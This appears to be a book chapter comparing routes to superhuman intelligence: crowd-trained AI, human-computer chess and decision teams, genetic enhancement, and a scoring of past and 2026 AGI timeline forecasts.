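### How online crowds trained the machines

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Her team took its categories from a database of English nouns and used search engines to find pictures for each one. Many of the pictures didn't match their category, so people had to check them. Li first considered paying students to do it, but they would have needed about 90 years.

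She turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries sorted nearly a billion candidate pictures, and the finished collection had about 15 million in 22,000 categories. Several workers judged each picture separately, and the team kept it only if enough of them agreed. Harder categories needed more votes, so a "Burmese cat" needed more than a "cat". Condorcet's theorem applied well here because the workers could not see each other's answers. If each worker is right 90 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 99 percent of the time.

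For language models, most of the contributors didn't know they were contributing. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a larger stock of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Reddit users also helped choose the text, because OpenAI used their votes as a sign of quality. Pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few others had voted for made up about 4 percent of the available text but 22 percent of the training text.

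Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 270,000 years to finish them.

### Is a language model a form of collective intelligence?

A model trained on many people's work can do better than any of them, for the same reason that a crowd's average can. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the network always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a given player's choice. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their mistakes were too similar to cancel out.

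In that sense the network's move is like the result of a vote among thousands of players who never met. But collective intelligence belongs to a group, and the players take no part when the network chooses a move. They can't object, learn from each other or add a new idea. A language model is better described as a product of collective intelligence than as an example of it. Later training on problems with checkable answers also gives models abilities that the original writers may not have had.

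Machine intelligence can weaken the online groups whose writing it learned from. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25 percent relative to similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot saves time, but nobody else can read, correct or build on the exchange.

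If people stop writing in public, later models will have less new human text to learn from. How much this matters depends on the field. In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program entirely on games against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go has exact rules, so the program could learn which moves won without human examples. It could not have learned from self-play what a new law does in practice or how patients describe a new disease.

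### Chess players with computers

Even if machines no longer needed people's data, people and machines together might still do better than machines alone. In 1993, Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit human-computer teams. He hoped this would help research on intelligence amplification as much as letting computers enter tournaments had helped AI. Kasparov had a similar idea after losing to Deep Blue. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the aim as a synthesis of the best of both. In June 1998, he tied 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have evened out a difference in skill.

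A larger test came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament that let players use any help they liked. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about 0.3 percent of the available game points.

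The amateurs ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers and compared the results. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong human colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. Kasparov argued that a good way of working with machines could matter more than skill at chess or the power of the machine. Four games are a small sample, but later research supports part of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in human-computer teams and as operators of programs that played alone. Skill at working with programs was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess.

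The teams' advantage soon shrank. In the second tournament, in 2006, a program playing by itself came third. The organizers then expected to lengthen the games so that people could play "a more constructive role" (Nickel, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). By June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants were letting their programs play automatically. The program Rybka, running on 32 processors under the name Mission Control, won the qualifying event, and five of the ten finalists were programs without human partners (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*).

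Human help was still useful in the final, where Mission Control finished only sixth. In the first round, its opponents steered the game into a sharp opening and then played a move outside its stored openings. Rybka could look about 20 half-moves ahead, but the sacrifice that made the attack work lay just beyond that, and by the time the program could find it, the game was lost. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, notes that human-computer teams took the first four places, though one of them used human help in only two of its nine games.

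Tournament results depend partly on luck, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the later program's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. They were probably a little better at finding the best move, but not clearly better overall.

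By 2017 a program had won a major freestyle chess event, with the best human-computer team in third place. Such teams kept their advantage longest in correspondence chess, in which players may use computers and think for days. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls beating strong opponents a few years earlier with moves that programs of the time had missed. After programs with neural networks appeared, he won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

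These draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw. Once both sides play almost perfectly, even a useful human partner has almost no chance of changing the result. Science and business have no such limit on how good a result can be, so chess is a poor guide to how long people will remain useful there.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the experiments involved decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review. The researchers used Hedges' *g*, the same kind of standardized difference as in the drug trials, with a correction for small samples.

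| What the human-AI team is compared with | Average difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger partner would have done better alone. One research group got opposite results on two tasks, using the same experimental setup and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both. In recognizing birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to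 overrule the AI.

A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, but giving the person the final say gets harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 27 of those. To do better than the AI would alone, the person has to choose the right side in more than 79 percent of the disagreements. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the figure rises to about 98 percent. Few people who are wrong on 30 questions in 100 could recognize their own mistakes that reliably.

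The meta-analysis covers few systems as capable as GPT-4 and leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. Its results were less discouraging for creative work such as writing, where the average difference was +0.19, though this could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, which may work better than having both answer the same question.

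Studies with stronger models mostly agree. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to make difficult treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. The same year, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to identify the condition in short medical scenarios. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, which was no better than people without them. This was partly because they left out symptoms when they described the case to the model.

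Results in business are better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems, and individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Teams with AI were the most likely to produce one of the best ideas. The experiment shows that AI helped people, but nobody tested the AI alone, so we can't tell whether people improved on what it would have produced by itself.

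In late 2026, people could still improve the strongest models' open-ended work, as Mollick did with Fable 5.2's website. They did so mostly by noticing what was wrong or deciding what was worth doing. No program can yet check such judgments reliably, so this advantage may last longer than the chess players' did.

### How machines help biology

The biotechnology route depends more and more on AI as well. One obstacle to editing many genes is that a variant linked to intelligence may be only a marker for the variant that affects it. In 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, a model that reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. If such tools raised the share of correctly chosen variants from half to 90 percent, making 75 useful edits would take about 83 edits in total instead of 150. But AlphaGenome predicts effects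 inside cells, not on thinking, so researchers would still need genetic and test data from very large numbers of people.

AI can also design the editing tools. In 2024 the company Profluent used a language model trained on protein sequences to create a gene editor that works in human cells.

Neuroscientists combined AI with online collaboration to map the wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. AI software traced the neurons through microscope images, and hundreds of researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes over the Internet. The map was completed in 2024, after corrections that took about 33 years' worth of full-time work. Without the software, the project would have been far too slow to attempt. Speech implants also rely on AI, using artificial neural networks to turn brain signals into words.

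Brain research may do more to advance machine intelligence than human intelligence. In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that research on copying brains would probably teach engineers how to build brain-like AI before anyone copied a brain.

Progress in machine intelligence will probably speed up the biotechnology route, though clinical trials and children's development will still take years. But AI also speeds up AI research, so biotechnology could advance faster than before and still fall further behind machine intelligence.

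### The case for enhancing people first

Some writers think people should try to change that order. In a 2014 article, Bostrom wrote that "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence would be to improve human thinking first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He did not expect enhanced people to keep up with machines, and he accepted that they would bring machine superintelligence sooner because they would be better computer scientists. But he argued that more competent people would manage the transition better, and that this would be worth some lost time.

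In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) gives a fuller defense. He works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and believes that advanced AI would kill everyone if people built it with present knowledge. His main argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery requires more knowledge than cutting someone open. Engineers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, but a fatal mistake in controlling it would leave nobody to try again. People therefore have to work out control in advance, so extra intelligence should help more with control than with improving the AI's abilities.

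Benson-Tilsen also uses a "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced in 2006 to expose status quo bias. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably help. He admits this is not a proof. The argument's first premise is doubtful in this case, because much less intelligent people could not build advanced AI at all.

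Yudkowsky's position has shifted. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he doubted that enhancing human intelligence would be easier or safer than building AI. The brain did not evolve to be upgraded, so starting from scratch might be easier than rebuilding it. An enhanced person would start with human values, but large changes to the brain could damage those values, or the person's sanity, while raising intelligence.

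Yudkowsky now supports enhancement as a possible solution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI and suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might later work out how to control it. This requires governments to hold AI back for long enough, but enhancement need not be quick or easy. Benson-Tilsen describes Yudkowsky's proposal as depending on the same kind of delay.

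### Would there be time?

The delay would have to be very long. If safe editing of many genes takes three decades to develop, as Visscher and his co-authors thought it might, and the first edited children need another 25 years to grow up and train, they could start work in about 55 years. Embryo selection, drugs and implants would be faster, but so far they offer much smaller gains.

Enhancement must also speed up research on controlling AI more than research on building it. Suppose superhuman AI is 20 years away and a reliable method of controlling it is 30 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AI arrives in 10 years and the method in 15. The dangerous gap shrinks from ten years to five, but AI still comes first. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up work on control more than 1.5 times as much as work on AI. Benson-Tilsen's point about trial and error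 and the shortage of chips, which limits how much cleverer engineers could speed up AI, are both reasons to expect some difference. But research on control also needs experiments on large models, and nobody has good evidence that the difference would be big enough.

### Who would get it, and would they be wiser?

Price would limit access at first. In 2025 Herasight charged as much as $50,000 for its embryo predictions, on top of the cost of IVF. Even free tests would benefit people unequally, since the scores work less well for people without European ancestry. Someone who read a draft of Vinge's 1993 paper warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the warning seriously. He thought evolution had made people deadly competitors, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

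Benson-Tilsen answers that widely available enhancement would make the majority stronger and so better able to restrain a dangerous minority. He accepts that if only a few people had it, they might escape society's control. Wide access would probably take decades longer than first use, so this answer makes the problem of timing worse. Access to machine intelligence is also unequal, since a few companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

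Critics also object that intelligence is not wisdom. Benson-Tilsen replies that good judgment is a difficult mental task, so more intelligent people should be better at it. Experiments support him in some situations. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had people repeatedly play a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Groups with higher and lower intelligence scores started about equally cooperative. Cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others, mainly because the higher scorers were better at keeping to a strategy whose benefits came later.

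Political questions are harder. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that was tricky to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it better. When the same numbers were about gun control, those people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics than if it didn't. A 2021 replication also found this political bias, including in people who were good with numbers, but no sign that it was stronger in them.

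The question of how dangerous AI is is closer to the political case, because careers and fortunes depend on the answer. Benson-Tilsen expects that more intelligent researchers would see the danger and stop, though he concedes that even very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. But the main obstacle may be competition rather than a lack of understanding. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful models. Each company could reasonably expect its rivals to continue if it stopped. More intelligent leaders might be better at negotiating a joint halt, but they would still need a way to verify that everyone complied.

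## Which route did forecasters think most likely, and how have they done?

Many people who wrote about superhuman intelligence in the 1990s and 2000s had a view on which route would reach it first, and several chose a route other than machines working on their own. They rarely gave probabilities, so the fairest way to judge them is by the route they favored, any date they gave and their reasons.

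### Vinge changes his mind

In 1993 Vinge thought intelligence amplification, in the broad sense that included networks, was very likely "a much easier road" than AI alone. He reasoned that improving existing minds ought to be easier than finding out how minds work and then building one. Of all the projects he recommended, he thought work on the worldwide Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help their administrators gave each other there.

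Usenet shows that a network can be very useful to experts, but a fast-growing technology won't necessarily reach a particular goal. The futurist Alexander Chislenko warned against assuming otherwise in his response to Vinge's essay, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick, Hanson and others, 1998). He observed that people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak. Population growth and then energy use had each seemed to be the trend that mattered, until it slowed. He was wrong to expect that people would soon lose interest in computer speed too, but his warning fits the Internet fairly well.

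The argument from working minds has a weakness too, since, as Yudkowsky later objected, the brain did not evolve to be upgraded.

By the time of IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, Vinge no longer had a favorite and expected some combination of his five scenarios. Two years later he told a conference of AI researchers that he thought they would eventually achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for. He still found amplification attractive, but the reasons in his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* have more to do with safety than with likelihood. Amplification might let researchers keep up with events as the change approached, and together with the Internet it would let large numbers of thoughtful people advise on what to do.

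### Kurzweil and Brooks expect a merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected people to merge with their technology, using billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to extend its abilities. He assumed that the brain's capacity was fixed at about 100 trillion connections, while the power of the artificial part would at least double every year. If that part began with a thousandth of the brain's power, it would catch up after ten doublings and be a thousand times as powerful after twenty. Kurzweil accepted that the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking, but he regarded the result as human even if it was no longer biological. Judged by where the extra thinking would happen, his forecast belongs to the machine route, although people remain part of the system.

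Kurzweil was unusual in giving a detailed timetable. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. Scientists would understand every region of the brain in detail by about 2025, which would provide the software. Computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Elsewhere in the book, he put the singularity at 2045.

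Rodney Brooks also expected a merger before any stand-alone superhuman intelligence, though he thought it would be gradual. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, he strongly suspected that no machine would have recognizably human intelligence before 2030. He saw no need to fear a takeover by intelligent machines, because he expected people to stay ahead of them by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

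This assumes installing a technology in a person takes no longer than installing it in a machine. But a company can put a new chip in a data center as soon as the factory delivers it, while a brain implant needs years of trials and then an operation on every user.

### Machines, copied brains and biology

Bostrom favored machines in the longer run because they could be faster than brains, have better designs and be copied with all their knowledge. He thought imitating the brain was the surest way to build them eventually, since researchers could reverse-engineer it piece by piece, but that a less natural or hybrid approach might well succeed sooner. In 2009 he gave no date, writing that it could take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that people should take each possibility seriously.

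He had been bolder in 1998, when *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he guessed that AI built from scratch would succeed fairly soon after hardware became adequate, perhaps within a few years. He thought neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve designs by mutation and selection) were more promising than classical AI, which relies on explicit rules. He thought copied brains might come first only if the software problem proved very hard.

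Hanson did expect the software problem to be very hard. In the same collection he wrote that people would probably begin copying human minds into computers within a century, though he doubted that runaway growth would follow. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world where brain emulations arrive before other human-level AI. He based this order partly on asking AI researchers how far their specialties had moved toward human ability in 20 years. They usually said 5 to 10 percent of the way, and at that rate reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Anders Sandberg's slides for a 2013 talk, *What if we succeed*, compare emulation to the tortoise and AI to the hare.

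The investor Esther Dyson told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that the singularity she was interested in would come "from biology rather than machines". She gave no mechanism or date, so her remark is as much a statement of interest as a forecast. In *Thinking Aloud About Thinking Machines* (2015), she asked what would happen if someone combined artificial intelligence with artificial life. Pearce better represents the biological route because he explained how people might repeatedly improve themselves.

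### The doubters

Other people in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report thought none of the routes would succeed soon. Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He pointed out that being able to imagine a future is not evidence for it, and gave domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars as examples. He was right, but his examples were all predictions that had failed, and he left out some that came true, such as space travel and pocket telephones.

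Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, didn't expect superhuman intelligence for a long time, and said he didn't know why he felt that way. The only difficulty he mentioned was dexterity. He doubted that machines could match people's ability to use their fingers and bodies, even if they became intellectually more capable. Superhuman intelligence doesn't require dexterity, so this is hardly an objection to it, but it was a good guess about what would be hard for machines.

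The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought life and intelligence were far more complex than enthusiasts believed, and doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI systems had overturned some of his most basic beliefs, and that this frightened him.

Max More, a philosopher who contributed to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI. He doubted, as fewer others did, that much greater intelligence would quickly follow. He noted that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter.

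In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked a new group of experts when computers would be as capable as human brains. One answered 2029 and another said "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017), so experts still disagreed after nine more years of evidence.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys of conference audiences provide more answers, but from a narrower range of people. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. No technique had strong support from more than a few of them, but they largely agreed that combining many approaches was better than relying on one.

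They also considered what would happen if the field received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, this changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and several thought so much money would slow the work down.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected replies from 35 people, about 41 percent of those attending a conference in Oxford that January. They asked how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble the brain. Eight people expected a very close copy, 12 expected something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected something completely artificial. Differences this small could arise by chance even if opinion were evenly split, so the group had no measurable preference. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to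 take the results with "a large grain of salt".

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these early surveys in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Two groups had attended conferences that the researchers organized or hosted, the third was a Greek association for AI, and the fourth was 100 of the field's most cited living authors. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose more than one.

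Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience, each with 42 percent. Artificial neural networks had 40 percent, faster hardware 37 percent and large datasets 36 percent. The last three together produced the breakthrough in image recognition while the survey was under way.

Support for whole brain emulation was 29 percent overall, but 46 percent among people at the artificial general intelligence conferences and zero among the most cited authors. The conference group supplied about two-thirds of the votes for emulation.

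| Survey | Replies | What the machine must do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These are median answers, and all three surveys drew many of their respondents from people who had chosen to attend a conference on advanced AI, which may have affected the results considerably. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 participants at AI@50, a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, answered a poll question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

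The surveys are even less useful for comparing the three routes, because none included a question about whether biotechnology or the Internet might produce superhuman intelligence before machines did. The respondents were people interested in AI, who ranked different ways of building it and said when they expected success.

Müller and Bostrom did ask about the step beyond human level. The median respondent thought that machines able to do most professions would have a 10 percent chance of greatly surpassing everyone in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within 30. The most cited authors gave medians of 5 and 50 percent, which were closer to More's view.

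### Do more routes make success more likely?

In 1993 Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and in 2010 he called it one of the strongest arguments for the singularity. He noted that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the routes he listed, and that many of them didn't know they were part of the enterprise.

If three routes each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance remains 10 percent.

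Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all three routes need some shared condition, such as continued progress in hardware, which has probability *h*. If the condition holds, each route succeeds independently with probability *q*. The chance of at least one success is

P = *h* × (1 − (1 − *q*)³)

In the table, *h* × *q* is always 10 percent, so each route on its own is equally likely to succeed in every row.

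| Chance of the shared condition (*h*) | Chance of each route if it holds (*q*) | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

Extra routes therefore help much more when each faces its own difficulties than when one shared difficulty could stop them all. The most important shared requirement was computer hardware, which biology depended on less than the other routes did. In the third row, making biology independent of hardware raises the total from 17.5 to 23.5 percent. A large enough war or other catastrophe could stop all the routes, which is why Vinge made an exception for catastrophes when he repeated his forecast.

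The argument is also weaker when one route is much more likely to succeed than the others. If machine intelligence has a 50 percent chance and the other two routes have 5 percent each, including them raises the total only to 55 percent.

Hardware kept improving, so the shared condition held, but this brought only machines close to superhuman intelligence. Faster computers also helped networks and interfaces, but they didn't make people read faster or brain surgery less risky.

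### How the forecasts have done

By December 2026 nobody had publicly reached superhuman intelligence by any route, so the forecasts can be judged only by which route has come closest.

| Forecaster | Expected to come first | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Amplification or the Internet | 2005 to 2030 | Machines are ahead; date still open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | AI built from scratch | By about 2033 | Right about the route so far; date still open |
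| Kurzweil, 2005 | People merged with machines | Turing test by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Machines have passed a short Turing test; no merger |
| Brooks, 2008 | People merged with machines | Human-like AI probably after 2030 | Machines are ahead; date still open |
| Dyson, 2008 | Biology | None | Biology is far behind |
| Hofstadter, 2008 | Nothing soon | More than two centuries away | Looks far too late |
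| Hanson, 2016 | Copied brains | Within about a century | Emulation is far behind other AI |

Bostrom has the best record of predicting the route, especially in preferring neural networks to explicit rules. But by 2009 he had gone from giving a fairly specific date for superhuman intelligence to saying that nobody could know when it would arrive, which in hindsight looks too cautious. Vinge's bets on enhanced humans and computer networks have done badly, as has his 2012 forecast about the public, though he deserves credit for being willing to drop his early ranking of the routes.

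Vinge's predicted dates have held up better than his predictions about routes. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on hardware trends, and his range resembles estimates made at the time for hardware alone. At an August 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought single neurons might compute so much that existing computers were ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would have taken until about 2042. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

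Vinge's range ends in 2030, four years from now. If a machine crosses the threshold by then, he will have been right about the date but wrong about which route was easiest. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

However, a correct date would not prove much about a forecaster's skill. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whatever year people make them. If every generation predicts AI in about 25 years, one will eventually be right. Vinge knew of this problem because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. He therefore named specific years, and he kept to them in 2008 and 2010. Sandberg added in his 2013 slides that amateurs had predicted AI about as well as experts.

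The surveys are harder to score. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom gave a 10 percent chance of success by 2022, so they expected no success by then. Recent progress makes a median of 2040 or 2050 look late but doesn't refute it. The AGI-09 group's opinion about money has done worse. Companies now spend far more than $100 billion a year on AI, mostly on chips and data centers, and the strongest models could not exist without that spending.

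In Oxford in 2011, a participant was asked what would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years, and listed several possibilities, including AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the proofs of late 2026 meet that standard, the participant's answer implies human-level machine intelligence in 2031 or earlier.

The forecasters' reasoning has a mixed record. Kurzweil and Vinge were right to trust the trend in hardware. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, supercomputers were fast enough before Kurzweil's date and graphics cards only a few years after it. But Kurzweil expected the software to come from a detailed understanding of the brain. On a question-and-answer page on his website, he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but nobody has such models. Machines passed the five-minute Turing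 test in 2025 because engineers had trained them on human writing.

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries went wrong because he assumed that progress would continue at the pace of the previous 20 years, and that each specialty would have to reach human level separately. A single training method then produced rapid progress in vision, language and programming. But his preference for emulation was reasonable given what researchers told him.

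In his 2005 slides, Vinge also described what failure would look like. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each equal improvement would require multiplying the hardware again. Something like this turned out to be true of language models, whose prediction error falls only slowly as computing power grows. This didn't stop progress, because companies were willing to keep multiplying the computing power.

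### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasters in 2026 mostly take the machine route for granted and disagree about the date. Even specialists' estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, of 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

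The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

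In November the group made a larger change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

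The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen this century. Their two answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2047, about the same chance that the AI Futures Project gives for reaching its own milestone before 2028.

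The difference between the milestones doesn't explain a gap of 20 years. The AI Futures Project gives the earlier date even though its milestone requires beating top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panel's milestone is stricter in another way, because it covers "every" occupation rather than "virtually all tasks". A single occupation that depends on personal trust or years of local knowledge could therefore delay it for a long time.

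Timing may explain more of the difference, because the panel answered about six months earlier. At that time, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. In November METR estimated a doubling every 3.6 months for tasks that AI completes half the time. If the task length at 80 percent success grew equally fast, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year.

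The Forecasting Research Institute panel probably underestimated progress in software. Its superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success in 2028, and its experts expected this in 2030, but METR's trend implies early 2027. This is a good reason to expect the panel's later milestones sooner as well, though it's unclear how much sooner, because software tasks measure only part of the work done across all professions.

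The AI Futures Project's forecasts also deserve caution. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. It is sensible to update a forecast on new evidence, but reversals within a year or so suggest that the estimates depend heavily on the latest results. The group's claims for 2027 can at least be tested in about 13 months, whereas the panel's median dates are more than 20 years away.
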